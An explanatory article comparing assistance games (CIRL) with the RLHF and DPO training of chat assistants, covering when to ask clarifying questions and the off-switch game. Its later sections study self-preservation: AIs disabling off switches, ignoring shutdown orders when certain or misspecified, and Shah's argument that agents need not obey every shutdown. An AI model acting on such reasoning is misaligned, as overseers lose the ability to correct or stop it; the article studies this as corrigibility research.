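# Assistance games and instruction-tuned language model assistants: uncertainty about the user's goal and when to ask

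## What an assistance game is, and how a chat assistant is trained

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI system that works for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. Two players, a human and an assistant (the older papers call it a robot), receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The assistant learns this by watching the human act and, where the game allows it, by asking. Researchers developed the model between 2007 and 2016, with household robots and desktop helpers in mind.

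Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude come from a different line of research. Their developers take a network that predicts text and train it further to produce responses that score well. The score may come from human raters, from a second network that imitates raters, or from an automatic check. This procedure never requires anyone to write down the goals a user might have.

The difference matters most when a request is underspecified, meaning that it fits several goals that call for different responses. A user who types "shorten this report" may want a one-page summary or the same report with tighter sentences. In an assistance game, the assistant assigns a probability to each of these goals, whereas a chat assistant relies on the wording of the request and habits learned in training.

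### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the formal definition on which later work builds. The title's phrase, usually shortened to CIRL, was their name for the game. It has these parts:

- a set of world states $S$, for example every version the report could be in;
- a set of actions for the human, $A^H$, and another for the assistant, $A^R$;
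- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability of each next state given the present state and both actions;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters $\theta$, which encode what the human wants;
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which gives one number that counts for both players;
- a prior $P_0(s, \theta)$, the probabilities of each starting state and each $\theta$, which both players know;
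- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Almost anything that specifies the task can serve as $\theta$. For a programming job, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AssistanceZero* using the set of tests that the finished code should pass.

Play begins with a random draw of a starting state and a $\theta$ from the prior. The human sees $\theta$ and the assistant does not. At each step both see the current state, both act, and each sees what the other did. The assistant's policy (its rule for choosing actions) takes in the history of states and actions only, so it cannot read $\theta$ off the rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues write the quantity that the two players try to maximise, their joint expected return, as

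$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T \,\right]$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the two policies, $T$ is the number of steps, and $r_t$ is the shared reward $R$ that both players earn at step $t$. The expectation runs over every $\theta$ that the prior allows. An assistant that guesses the commonest goal and pursues it flat out therefore pays for all the times the guess is wrong. The sum also runs over the whole interaction, so an action that earns nothing now can be worth taking for what it makes possible later.

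What the assistant carries from one step to the next is its belief, a probability distribution over $\Theta$. In the version that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses, the human moves first at each step and the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule before it responds:

$$b^{+}(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

After the assistant sees a person act, the new probability of each goal is proportional to its old probability times the chance that a person with that goal would have acted this way. Suppose a human is building one of two shapes out of blocks. People who want shape A put the next block to the side 80 percent of the time, and people who want shape B do so 30 percent of the time. If the two shapes start out equally likely, one block to the side raises the probability of A to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73 percent. Those two percentages are the human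 model, the assumed rule by which a person with a given goal acts or speaks. Without a human model, the assistant can't infer anything from what it sees.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and this belief, so the assistant can discard the rest of the history without performing worse.

### Why a shared reward makes people teach and assistants learn

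The definition includes no bonus for teaching or learning, but both still increase the reward, as a small example from the CIRL paper shows. A human needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1 - \theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. She moves first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose the true $\theta$ is 0.51 and every value of $\theta$ is equally likely under the prior. If the human ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02, because paperclips are slightly better. A robot that assumes she is acting alone learns only that $\theta$ is above one half. Its average estimate of $\theta$ becomes 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own move, but the robot infers that she is indifferent between the two and makes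 50 of each, worth 50. The total value rises from 46.9 to 51.

So the human does better by acting in a way that would be slightly foolish if she were alone, because the robot's output counts for her too. This result separates CIRL from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a machine watches an expert and infers the reward the expert is pursuing. That technique assumes the expert performs the task as efficiently as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that efficient performance is in general not the best way to teach, and concluded that designers should expect users to depart from it.

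With no information about $\theta$, the robot does best by making 50 of each, which is worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is. If $\theta$ is 0.9 and the robot has watched the human make two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 81. The robot has a reason to learn about $\theta$ because the human's reward is also its own, so asking the human a question can be worth the effort.

### Where the model came from

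In their 2007 conference paper *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues already described an assistant that watches a person pursue a goal the assistant cannot see and picks actions to reduce the overall cost. Their examples included organising tasks for office workers and helping people with dementia. They built on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model in which one decision-maker acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. The person's goal was the hidden part of the state. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) named this class of problems hidden-goal MDPs, and Fern and colleagues (2014) described it in detail in a journal article, which later papers usually cite as the origin.

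Those models treat the person as part of the environment, acting by a fixed rule that the assistant works around. CIRL turned the person into a second player who also chooses a policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this step crucial, since a person who follows a fixed rule has no occasion to teach. CIRL also fixes the robot's objective as the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, because a robot that learns from someone's mornings that people want coffee should not acquire the goal of drinking coffee itself.

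Stuart Russell, a co-author of the CIRL paper, argued in his book for general readers, *Human Compatible* (2019), that engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives and build them to be uncertain about what people want. Researchers have since adopted the name "assistance game" and relaxed parts of the definition. For instance, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops the assumption that both players see the whole state. In that setting, an assistant that shares the human's reward perfectly can still have reason to interfere with what the human observes.

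### The chat pipeline in its 2022 form

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers adjust the network over an enormous quantity of text so that it gives high probability to the token that really comes next. The resulting model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as a web page of exam exercises would.

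Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned such a model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The parts of their method are still the ones to know, although no developer would copy it unchanged today.

In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate example responses that about 40 contractors, the labellers, wrote for about 13,000 prompts. The labellers wrote some of the prompts themselves. Others came from customers trying out earlier models, and for these the labellers had to infer what the customer wanted. The researchers told them to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear, which removed the cases where a clarifying question would have been most natural.

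**Preference comparisons.** For a larger set of 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$.

**The reward model.** The researchers then trained a second network to take in a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and output a single number $r(x, y)$. They fitted it with a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, after the two authors who proposed it in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

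$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The gap between two scores is the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. A gap of 0 means a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 means 73 percent, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ averaged over the pairs, which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. The loss depends only on the gaps, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

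The function $r(x, y)$ does not take $\theta$ as an input. In the "shorten this report" example, suppose 60 percent of labellers think the user wants a summary and therefore prefer the summary, while the other 40 percent prefer the tightened text. The formula fits a gap of about 0.4 in favour of the summary. It would fit the same gap if every labeller agreed on what the user wanted but they split the same way over which response was better written. Disagreement about the goal and disagreement about quality are combined in one number, and no later step can separate them.

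**Optimisation with a penalty.** The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in ordinary pretraining, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The logarithm is large when $\pi$ gives a response much more probability than $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ did, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this is penalised. (The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, hence "KL penalty".) The researchers added the penalty because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for labellers, and a model that optimises hard against it will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Each episode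 consists of one prompt, one response and the reward model's score, so whatever the user would have typed next has no effect on training.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the model learned to satisfy labellers, and two labellers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also note that labellers did not write the customers' prompts, so a response could fit a labeller's reading of a prompt without being what the customer meant.

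### What developers have added since

The big developers of commercial assistants publish little about how they train them. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes everything, so its Olmo 3 gives the best view of recent practice, though the most widely used assistants will differ in ways outsiders cannot check. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material that already included instructions and worked reasoning, and then on long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the training that then made it an assistant took about nine.

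The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, was trained with SFT on about 2.15 million prompts, compared with 13,000 for InstructGPT. Language models wrote many of the example responses, including 200,000 simulated sessions with software tools. In 42 percent of those sessions the user speaks more than once, and in some the assistant declines to continue because it lacks information.

The preference stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method by Rafailov and colleagues that does without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. Under the penalised objective above, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Solve for the reward and it equals $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The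 Bradley-Terry formula compares two responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels, and developers can train the model directly on pairs by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In Olmo 3, the pairs no longer come from people. For many of the roughly 260,000 prompts, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from a large model and the rejected one from a model about fifty times smaller, with no one comparing the two. For others, a GPT model judged a pool of responses. The researchers included weak responses in the pool and used the worst as the rejected example, because pairs chosen from uniformly good responses had taught the model being trained little. About 10,000 of the prompts are conversations of several turns. The two versions of each conversation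 differ only in the last turn, so the comparison doesn't test whether an earlier turn set the conversation up well.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that a program can check. The model produces a group of responses to each prompt, each response gets a score, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A mathematics answer scores 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. Code has to pass tests, and a response to an instruction with explicit constraints has to meet all of them. A program can't check open-ended chat this way, so another language model scores each response between 0 and 1. About 50,000 of the roughly 172,000 prompts in this stage are general chat. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite one source of chat prompts for clarity before training. Another source consists of real user conversations and includes ambiguous requests.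 The researchers also dropped the KL penalty, describing this as common practice, and saw no over-optimisation as a result.

The stages do not always come in this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's predecessor. For the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, it lists SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a further alignment stage. One experimental branch of Olmo 3 skips SFT.

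The other addition is written rules of behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented a first draft of a document on how the company's models should behave. The draft's defaults, as listed in the forum post *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included asking clarifying questions when necessary. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that it trains models towards the document and tests them against it, but concedes that its production models do not yet fully follow it. The document's defaults are a "best guess" at what people want when they have not said. One reason the company gives for writing such things down, which could come from a paper on assistance games, is that the assistant sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. But people at OpenAI work out in advance what a model should do under that uncertainty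 and write the answer into a rule, whereas an assistance-game agent would work it out from its belief about the particular user.

### The two designs side by side

An assistance game is a problem and the chat pipeline is a training procedure, so strictly speaking they do not compete. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to see assistance games replace learning from human ratings in the later training of language models. But someone must first specify the set $\Theta$, the prior and the human model. This takes a line of algebra for office supplies, but nobody has done it for everything people type into a chat window. The chat pipeline needs only prompts and some way to score responses, which largely explains why it is the one in use.

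The last row of the table covers only what each design computes explicitly. A network trained on trillions of words may well have something like a belief about its user encoded in its activations. The training objectives above neither require this nor rule it out.

| | Assistance game | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the goal | The human, who sees θ; the assistant starts from a prior | The user who wrote the prompt; labellers infer it | The user who wrote the prompt; judge models and checkers work from the text, a reference answer or tests |
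| What the design optimises | Joint expected return, averaged over possible θ | Reward-model score minus a KL penalty | DPO loss on preference pairs, then scores from checkers and a judge model |
| Over how many turns | The whole interaction | One response | One response; in multi-turn preference pairs, the last one |
| Explicit belief about the goal at run time | Yes, a distribution over Θ that changes with each human action | No | No |

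## How an assistance-game agent decides whether to ask

In an assistance game, asking a question is one of the assistant's actions and replying is one of the human's, so questions need no separate rule. If a question takes up the person's time or irritates them, that reduces the reward both players share. The assistant asks when asking has a higher expected total reward than any other action it could take next. In small cases, this comparison takes a few lines of arithmetic.

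### What an answer is worth

Take an assistant that faces a single decision and has a belief over the possible goals $\theta$. If it acts now, the best it can expect is $\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta)]$, the expected reward of whichever action does best on average. If it asks first, it receives a reply $o$, updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and picks the best action for the new belief. It doesn't know the reply in advance, so it averages over the replies it might get, each weighted by how likely the human model makes it. The difference between the two is the value of information:

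$$\text{VoI} = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta) \mid o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta)]$$

If asking a question reduces utility by $c$, the assistant should ask when $\text{VoI} > c$. The value of information is never negative, because the assistant can ignore the reply and do what it would have done anyway. It is zero when no possible reply would change the action, so an assistant can be very unsure about the goal and still gain nothing by asking.

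Suppose a user says "Portland". The assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to Portland, Oregon, and 0.2 to Portland, Maine. A correct response adds 10 to the utility, and asking which city the user means subtracts 3.

If the user wants a flight, a wrong guess is worth −20 because the assistant buys a ticket to the opposite coast. Booking a flight to Oregon without asking is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. Asking first always leads to the right city and is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so the assistant asks. The value of information is 10 − 4 = 6, twice the penalty of 3 for asking.

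If the user wants a weather forecast, a wrong guess is worth only −1. Answering for Oregon without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7.8, while asking is still worth 7. The value of information has dropped to 2.2, so the assistant answers.

The agent's belief and the question are the same in both cases, and only how bad a mistake would be differs. Expected information gain measures how much uncertainty a question removes and ignores the stakes, so it is 0.72 bits in both.

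The same arithmetic gives the confidence at which the assistant should stop asking. Let $p$ be the probability of the likelier city, $g$ the worth of a right response, and $-l$ the worth of a wrong one. Acting beats asking when $pg - (1-p)l > g - c$, which rearranges to

$$(1-p)(g+l) < c$$

The left side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by how much worse a mistake is than a correct response. For the flight that gap is 30, so the assistant should act without asking only if $1-p$ is below 3/30, or $p$ is above 0.9. For the forecast the gap is 11, so $p$ need only be above 8/11, or about 0.73. An assistant that is 85 percent sure the user means Oregon should therefore give the forecast without asking, but ask before booking the flight.

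Some language model agents ask a question whenever their confidence falls below a cutoff. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value of Information* that no single cutoff works across tasks, so developers have to tune it again for each one. Their agent instead weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. On 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by as much as 1.36 utility points where questions demanded a lot of effort.

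The Portland figures assume that the reply is truthful and tells the assistant which city the user means. If one reply in ten names the wrong city, perhaps because the user misreads the question, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) − 3 = 4, the same as booking at once. If the user answers "the usual one" and the assistant has no record of earlier trips, the assistant loses 3 by asking and its belief about the city doesn't change.

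### Asking in the middle of the work

So far the assistant has had one decision to make and one chance to ask. In a longer task it must also choose when to ask. This is where assistance differs from the older approach of learning a person's goal first and then acting on it.

The office-supplies game in the CIRL paper follows that older practice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it apprenticeship: the human and the robot take turns in a learning phase, then the robot works alone in a deployment phase with whatever it has learned. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah and colleagues (2020) examined what an agent loses through this split. They compared assistance with active reward learning, in which a system asks a person questions, estimates her reward function from the answers, and then acts to maximise the estimate. They proved that any active reward learning problem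 can be converted into a two-phase assistance problem, and vice versa. The communication phase contains only questions and answers, and in the action phase the agent no longer learns from the human. Anything else assistance can do must therefore come from merging the two phases.

In one example, a robot in a simulated kitchen has to bake a pie for a person called H. It doesn't know which filling she wants, and she is at work and can't answer. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts must either wait or guess. A robot that can act while it is still learning makes the crust, which every pie needs, and plans to ask H about the filling when she gets home, then finish the pie based on her answer.

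The robot also doesn't know how H would like it to dispose of food that has gone bad. This matters only if some of the ingredients are bad, so the robot waits to find out before asking. Let $q$ be the probability that the answer will matter, and $V$ its value if it does. Asking at the start has a net value of $qV - c$. Asking only once the need arises has a net value of $q(V - c)$, which is higher by $c(1-q)$. If $q$ is 0.1, and $V$ and $c$ are 6 and 3 as in the flight booking, asking early loses 2.4 on average and asking late gains 0.3. A system that must ask all its questions at the start would be right to leave this one out and guess if it finds bad apples. The calculation assumes that H will still be available to answer.

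In the third case, H helps with the cooking. The robot watches which fruit she picks up and learns which filling she wants without asking. Her action updates the robot's belief just as a reply would, and it takes her no extra effort because she was going to do it anyway.

The last point can change the answer in the Portland example too. Suppose the user will want three forecasts for the same city. If she never reacts to a wrong one, guessing Oregon each time is worth 3 × 7.8 = 23.4, while asking once at the start is worth 30 − 3 = 27, so asking is now better, though it wasn't for a single forecast. But if she corrects a wrong forecast immediately, the assistant can guess the first time and be right afterwards, which is worth 7.8 + 10 + 10 = 27.8. Guessing is then better again, because her correction gives the assistant the same information as an answer to the question. With three flights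 at the earlier stakes, guessing first would be worth only 4 + 10 + 10 = 24, so the assistant should still ask.

Shah and colleagues studied simple environments, and their results describe what an ideal solution does, however hard it is to compute. The results are still relevant to chat assistants, because reinforcement learning from human feedback separates learning from acting. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, finished comparing responses before the training that used their comparisons began, and long before any particular user typed a request. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) summarise the argument that assistance is the better paradigm because a single policy both learns and acts.

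### Asking permission

An assistant can also propose one plan and ask whether to go ahead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed this kind of question by studying when a machine would leave its own off switch alone. A machine that takes its objective for granted has a reason to disable the switch, since it can't achieve the objective once someone has turned it off.

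In the off-switch game, a robot can take an action worth $U$ to a human. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, compared with $\mathbb{E}[U]$ for acting.

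In the Portland case, let the action be booking the Oregon flight, so $U$ is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 4, as before. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human blocks the bad booking. Asking which city she means would be worth 10, ignoring the burden of the question, because if she answers "Maine" the agent can book the right flight instead of booking nothing.

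Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative $U$. They call the reasoning exactly analogous to the theorem that the value of information is never negative, since the human's choice reveals the sign of $U$. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth some average of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0, and the robot would do at least as well by picking the better of the two itself.

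The advantage of waiting shrinks as the assistant's belief becomes more certain, or if the human makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$, whether the booking is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e, or 8 − 12e, which falls below 4 if she errs more than a third of the time. The table shows the same calculation for more confident assistants.

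| Probability that the user means Oregon | Worth of booking at once | Worth of waiting for a verdict that is always right | Human error rate above which booking at once is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, the assistant gains nothing by waiting even if the human is always right, and any chance that she is mistaken makes it prefer to go ahead without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, waiting is optimal for a robot that is certain of $U$ only if the human is rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so nobody would want the car to let the child switch it off.

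A fixed error rate is a crude human model, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who lets the action proceed with probability

$$\pi_H(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable judge. With $\beta$ at 10, she would approve the good booking 73 percent of the time and the bad one 12 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, still better than 4. For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they derived the advantage of waiting over the next best option:

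$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi_H'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $C$ is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if overrulings came at random. The first term is what it gains because they depend on $U$. This gain grows with the robot's uncertainty, $\sigma^2$, and with the slope $\pi_H'$, which measures how sharply the human's approval responds to $U$.

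Two later papers extended this result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is boundedly rational, a robot with no uncertainty about what the human wants will disable its off switch.

Designers can also make an assistant too uncertain. An assistant built to treat the two Portlands as equally likely would ask before every forecast and produce a value of 7 each time, when answering for Oregon would have produced 7.8. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot likewise produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Forcing it to be more deferential than that lost more value when it had more actions to choose from.

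The original game also has no penalty for using the human's attention. With the earlier penalty of 3, waiting is worth 5 at a probability of 0.8, which is still better than acting. At 0.9, waiting is worth 6 but acting is worth more, so the assistant should book without asking. A small penalty is therefore enough to break the guarantee when the assistant is fairly confident.

### When the assistant knows something the human doesn't

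In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant, and the robot only has to ask her. Garber and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job that works on only one of the two versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which.

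Running the right code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Running the newer code on version 1.0 crashes the computer, which is worth −5. Running the older code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly, which is worth −1. Running nothing is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant always asks permission, and can only ask "shall I run it?". On version 1.0, the human faces an even chance of 3 or −5, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or 5, so she agrees. The average value over the four combinations is 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. So an optimal assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. If it had asked her about the older code, she would have wrongly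 refused on version 1.0 and wrongly agreed on version 2.0, because she can't see which code she is judging.

If the assistant could say which version the code was written for, the human would approve exactly the two good combinations, and always asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. More generally, the paper shows that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed loses nothing by leaving every decision to the human. If instead the human can communicate everything she has observed, the assistant never needs to defer.

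Between those extremes, giving the human more information can make the optimal assistant defer less often, and so can allowing limited communication between them. More information never lowers the expected reward in these games, but a designer who wants an assistant to consult people more often can't rely on keeping them better informed.

### Fully updated deference

In all these models the assistant asks or defers because it is uncertain, and it becomes less uncertain as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others have objected that the safety benefit therefore ends once an AI has learned all it can about what people want, because it then has no further reason to let anyone correct it. They call this the problem of fully updated deference.

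The objection also applies before the AI has finished learning. Suppose an AI considers three goals equally likely, and the best plan for each is worth 10 if that goal is the right one and 0 if it isn't. The people know their own goal but are less capable, and would achieve 6 if they switched the AI off and did the work themselves. Acting on a guess is worth only 3.3 on average, so being switched off is better. But the AI may also be able to stay on, watch people until it knows their goal, and then act. That is worth 10, minus any value lost by watching. If the loss is below 4, the AI does best by avoiding shutdown.

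Making the AI's uncertainty harder to remove doesn't solve this. If the AI believes that people's behaviour carries no information about the goal, it can't learn from them and has no reason to treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence of a mistake. If it has some uncertainty that no observation could remove, it averages over the remaining possibilities and acts as if it had one fixed objective.

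This would do little harm if the AI had learned the right goal, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error could make it certain of a wrong one. In the paper's game, one course of action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the human, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. A safe alternative is worth 1. In 10 percent of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the AI uses $2 + 52\theta$ instead.

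An AI with the faulty formula expects either 2 or 54 from the risky course, and both beat the safe alternative. An order to shut down may still give it information about $\theta$, but shutting down is worth 0, which looks worse than the risky course under either value of $\theta$, so the AI carries on whatever the human tells it. In 5 percent of cases, the formula is wrong and $\theta = 1$, and each of these cases loses 50. These losses lower the average by 2.5, and the most anyone can gain in this game is 2, so no strategy open to the human gives a positive expected result.

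This doesn't contradict the proofs about the off-switch game, which assume that the robot's belief is correct given the evidence. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble as a wrong sign. In the Portland example, an assistant whose list of goals contains only Oregon and Maine gives zero probability to Portland in Victoria, Australia. Bayes' rule multiplies old probabilities, so zero stays at zero. If the user says "no, not Oregon", the assistant becomes certain that the user means Maine.

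Rohin Shah, first author of the kitchen paper, answers the deference objection by arguing that an agent that really has learned what people want should need less correction. He thinks people distrust a machine that pursues a fixed objective because they expect the objective to be wrong, whereas an assistance-game agent would work hard to get it right first. If the agent had a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand of them to learn one more fact about human preferences would be worthwhile even if the fact had only a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything afterwards. He also doesn't think people would want the agent to obey every shutdown order, just as good parents wouldn't do whatever a furious toddler demanded of them.

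Shah grants that this holds only for an agent with the right human model and the right set of possible goals, and that nobody knows how to specify either. He thinks a slight error in the human model might cause a catastrophe, though he isn't sure that it would. So he and the critics largely agree about the mathematics. If the true goal is among those the agent considers, and the agent interprets people's behaviour correctly, its growing confidence is justified and its resistance to being switched off does little harm. If either condition fails, the agent can become certain while it is still wrong, and the people who notice can no longer rely on it to defer to them. Shah's reply therefore answers the objection for an ideal agent, but it is much less reassuring about one that engineers have to build, because an off switch is mainly there for cases in which they got something wrong.

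Neth (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. An AI may not learn people's actual preferences even if it values learning, and it may not value learning in the first place. The proof that information never has negative value covers agents that maximise expected reward and update by Bayes' rule, and a system designed another way need not do either.

The alternative is to build deference in directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. Carey tried this in his game by hard-coding the AI to obey a shutdown order. The human can then recommend the safe action first and order a shutdown next. A working AI takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores the recommendation but obeys the order and earns 0, for an average of 0.9. This works only as long as the faulty AI can't avoid the state in which it can receive the order. Rewarding the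 AI for accepting shutdown didn't work reliably either. If the reward was large, the AI shut down even when nothing was wrong. If the reward equaled what the AI expected to earn by carrying on, the outcome depended on whether avoiding the button brought it a trivial loss or gain.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* takes the idea further by giving the agent five objectives in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and the reward for the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. Under this ordering, an agent has a reason to wait for the user's verdict even when it is certain she means Oregon, whereas in the off-switch game it has that reason only while it has some doubt.

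## Why chat assistants answer when they could ask

An assistance-game agent asks when it expects the reply to be worth more than the trouble of asking. No step in the chat pipeline makes this comparison. How a chat assistant handles an underspecified request depends largely on which responses scored well in training, and the usual scoring methods arguably put questions at a disadvantage.

### Rating one response at a time

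Take the user who types "Portland" and wants a flight. Suppose developers show raters this request with two possible responses. One goes ahead with a flight to Oregon, and the other asks which Portland the user means. Suppose also that 80 percent of the raters read the request as Oregon and prefer the response that matches their reading, while the other 20 percent read it as Maine and prefer the question. The Oregon response then wins 80 percent of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a reward gap of

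$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

in favour of not asking.

If the user wants a weather forecast instead, the same raters split the same way and the gap is again 1.39. But under the payoffs used earlier, the assistant should ask before booking the flight and give the forecast without asking. The reward model can't learn this difference, because a comparison records which response a rater preferred but not by how much. A preference for avoiding a flight to the wrong coast therefore counts the same as a preference for avoiding the wrong forecast.

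With raters like these, the reward model scores answering above asking whenever more than half of them share the answer's interpretation of the request. The assistance-game agent needed to be 90 percent sure before booking the flight and about 73 percent sure before giving the forecast.

Optimisation then magnifies the raters' four-to-one preference for answering. The best policy under the penalised objective weights responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a reward gap of $\ln 4$ multiplies the odds of answering rather than asking by $4^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, that is $4^{10}$, or about a million. At the optimum, a model that previously asked nine times out of ten would ask about once in 100,000 times, even though one rater in five preferred asking.

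This example uses invented raters. Real raters might think ahead to the ticket and prefer the question, and developers could instruct them to. The argument applies only if raters settle on one reading of the request and judge both responses against it.

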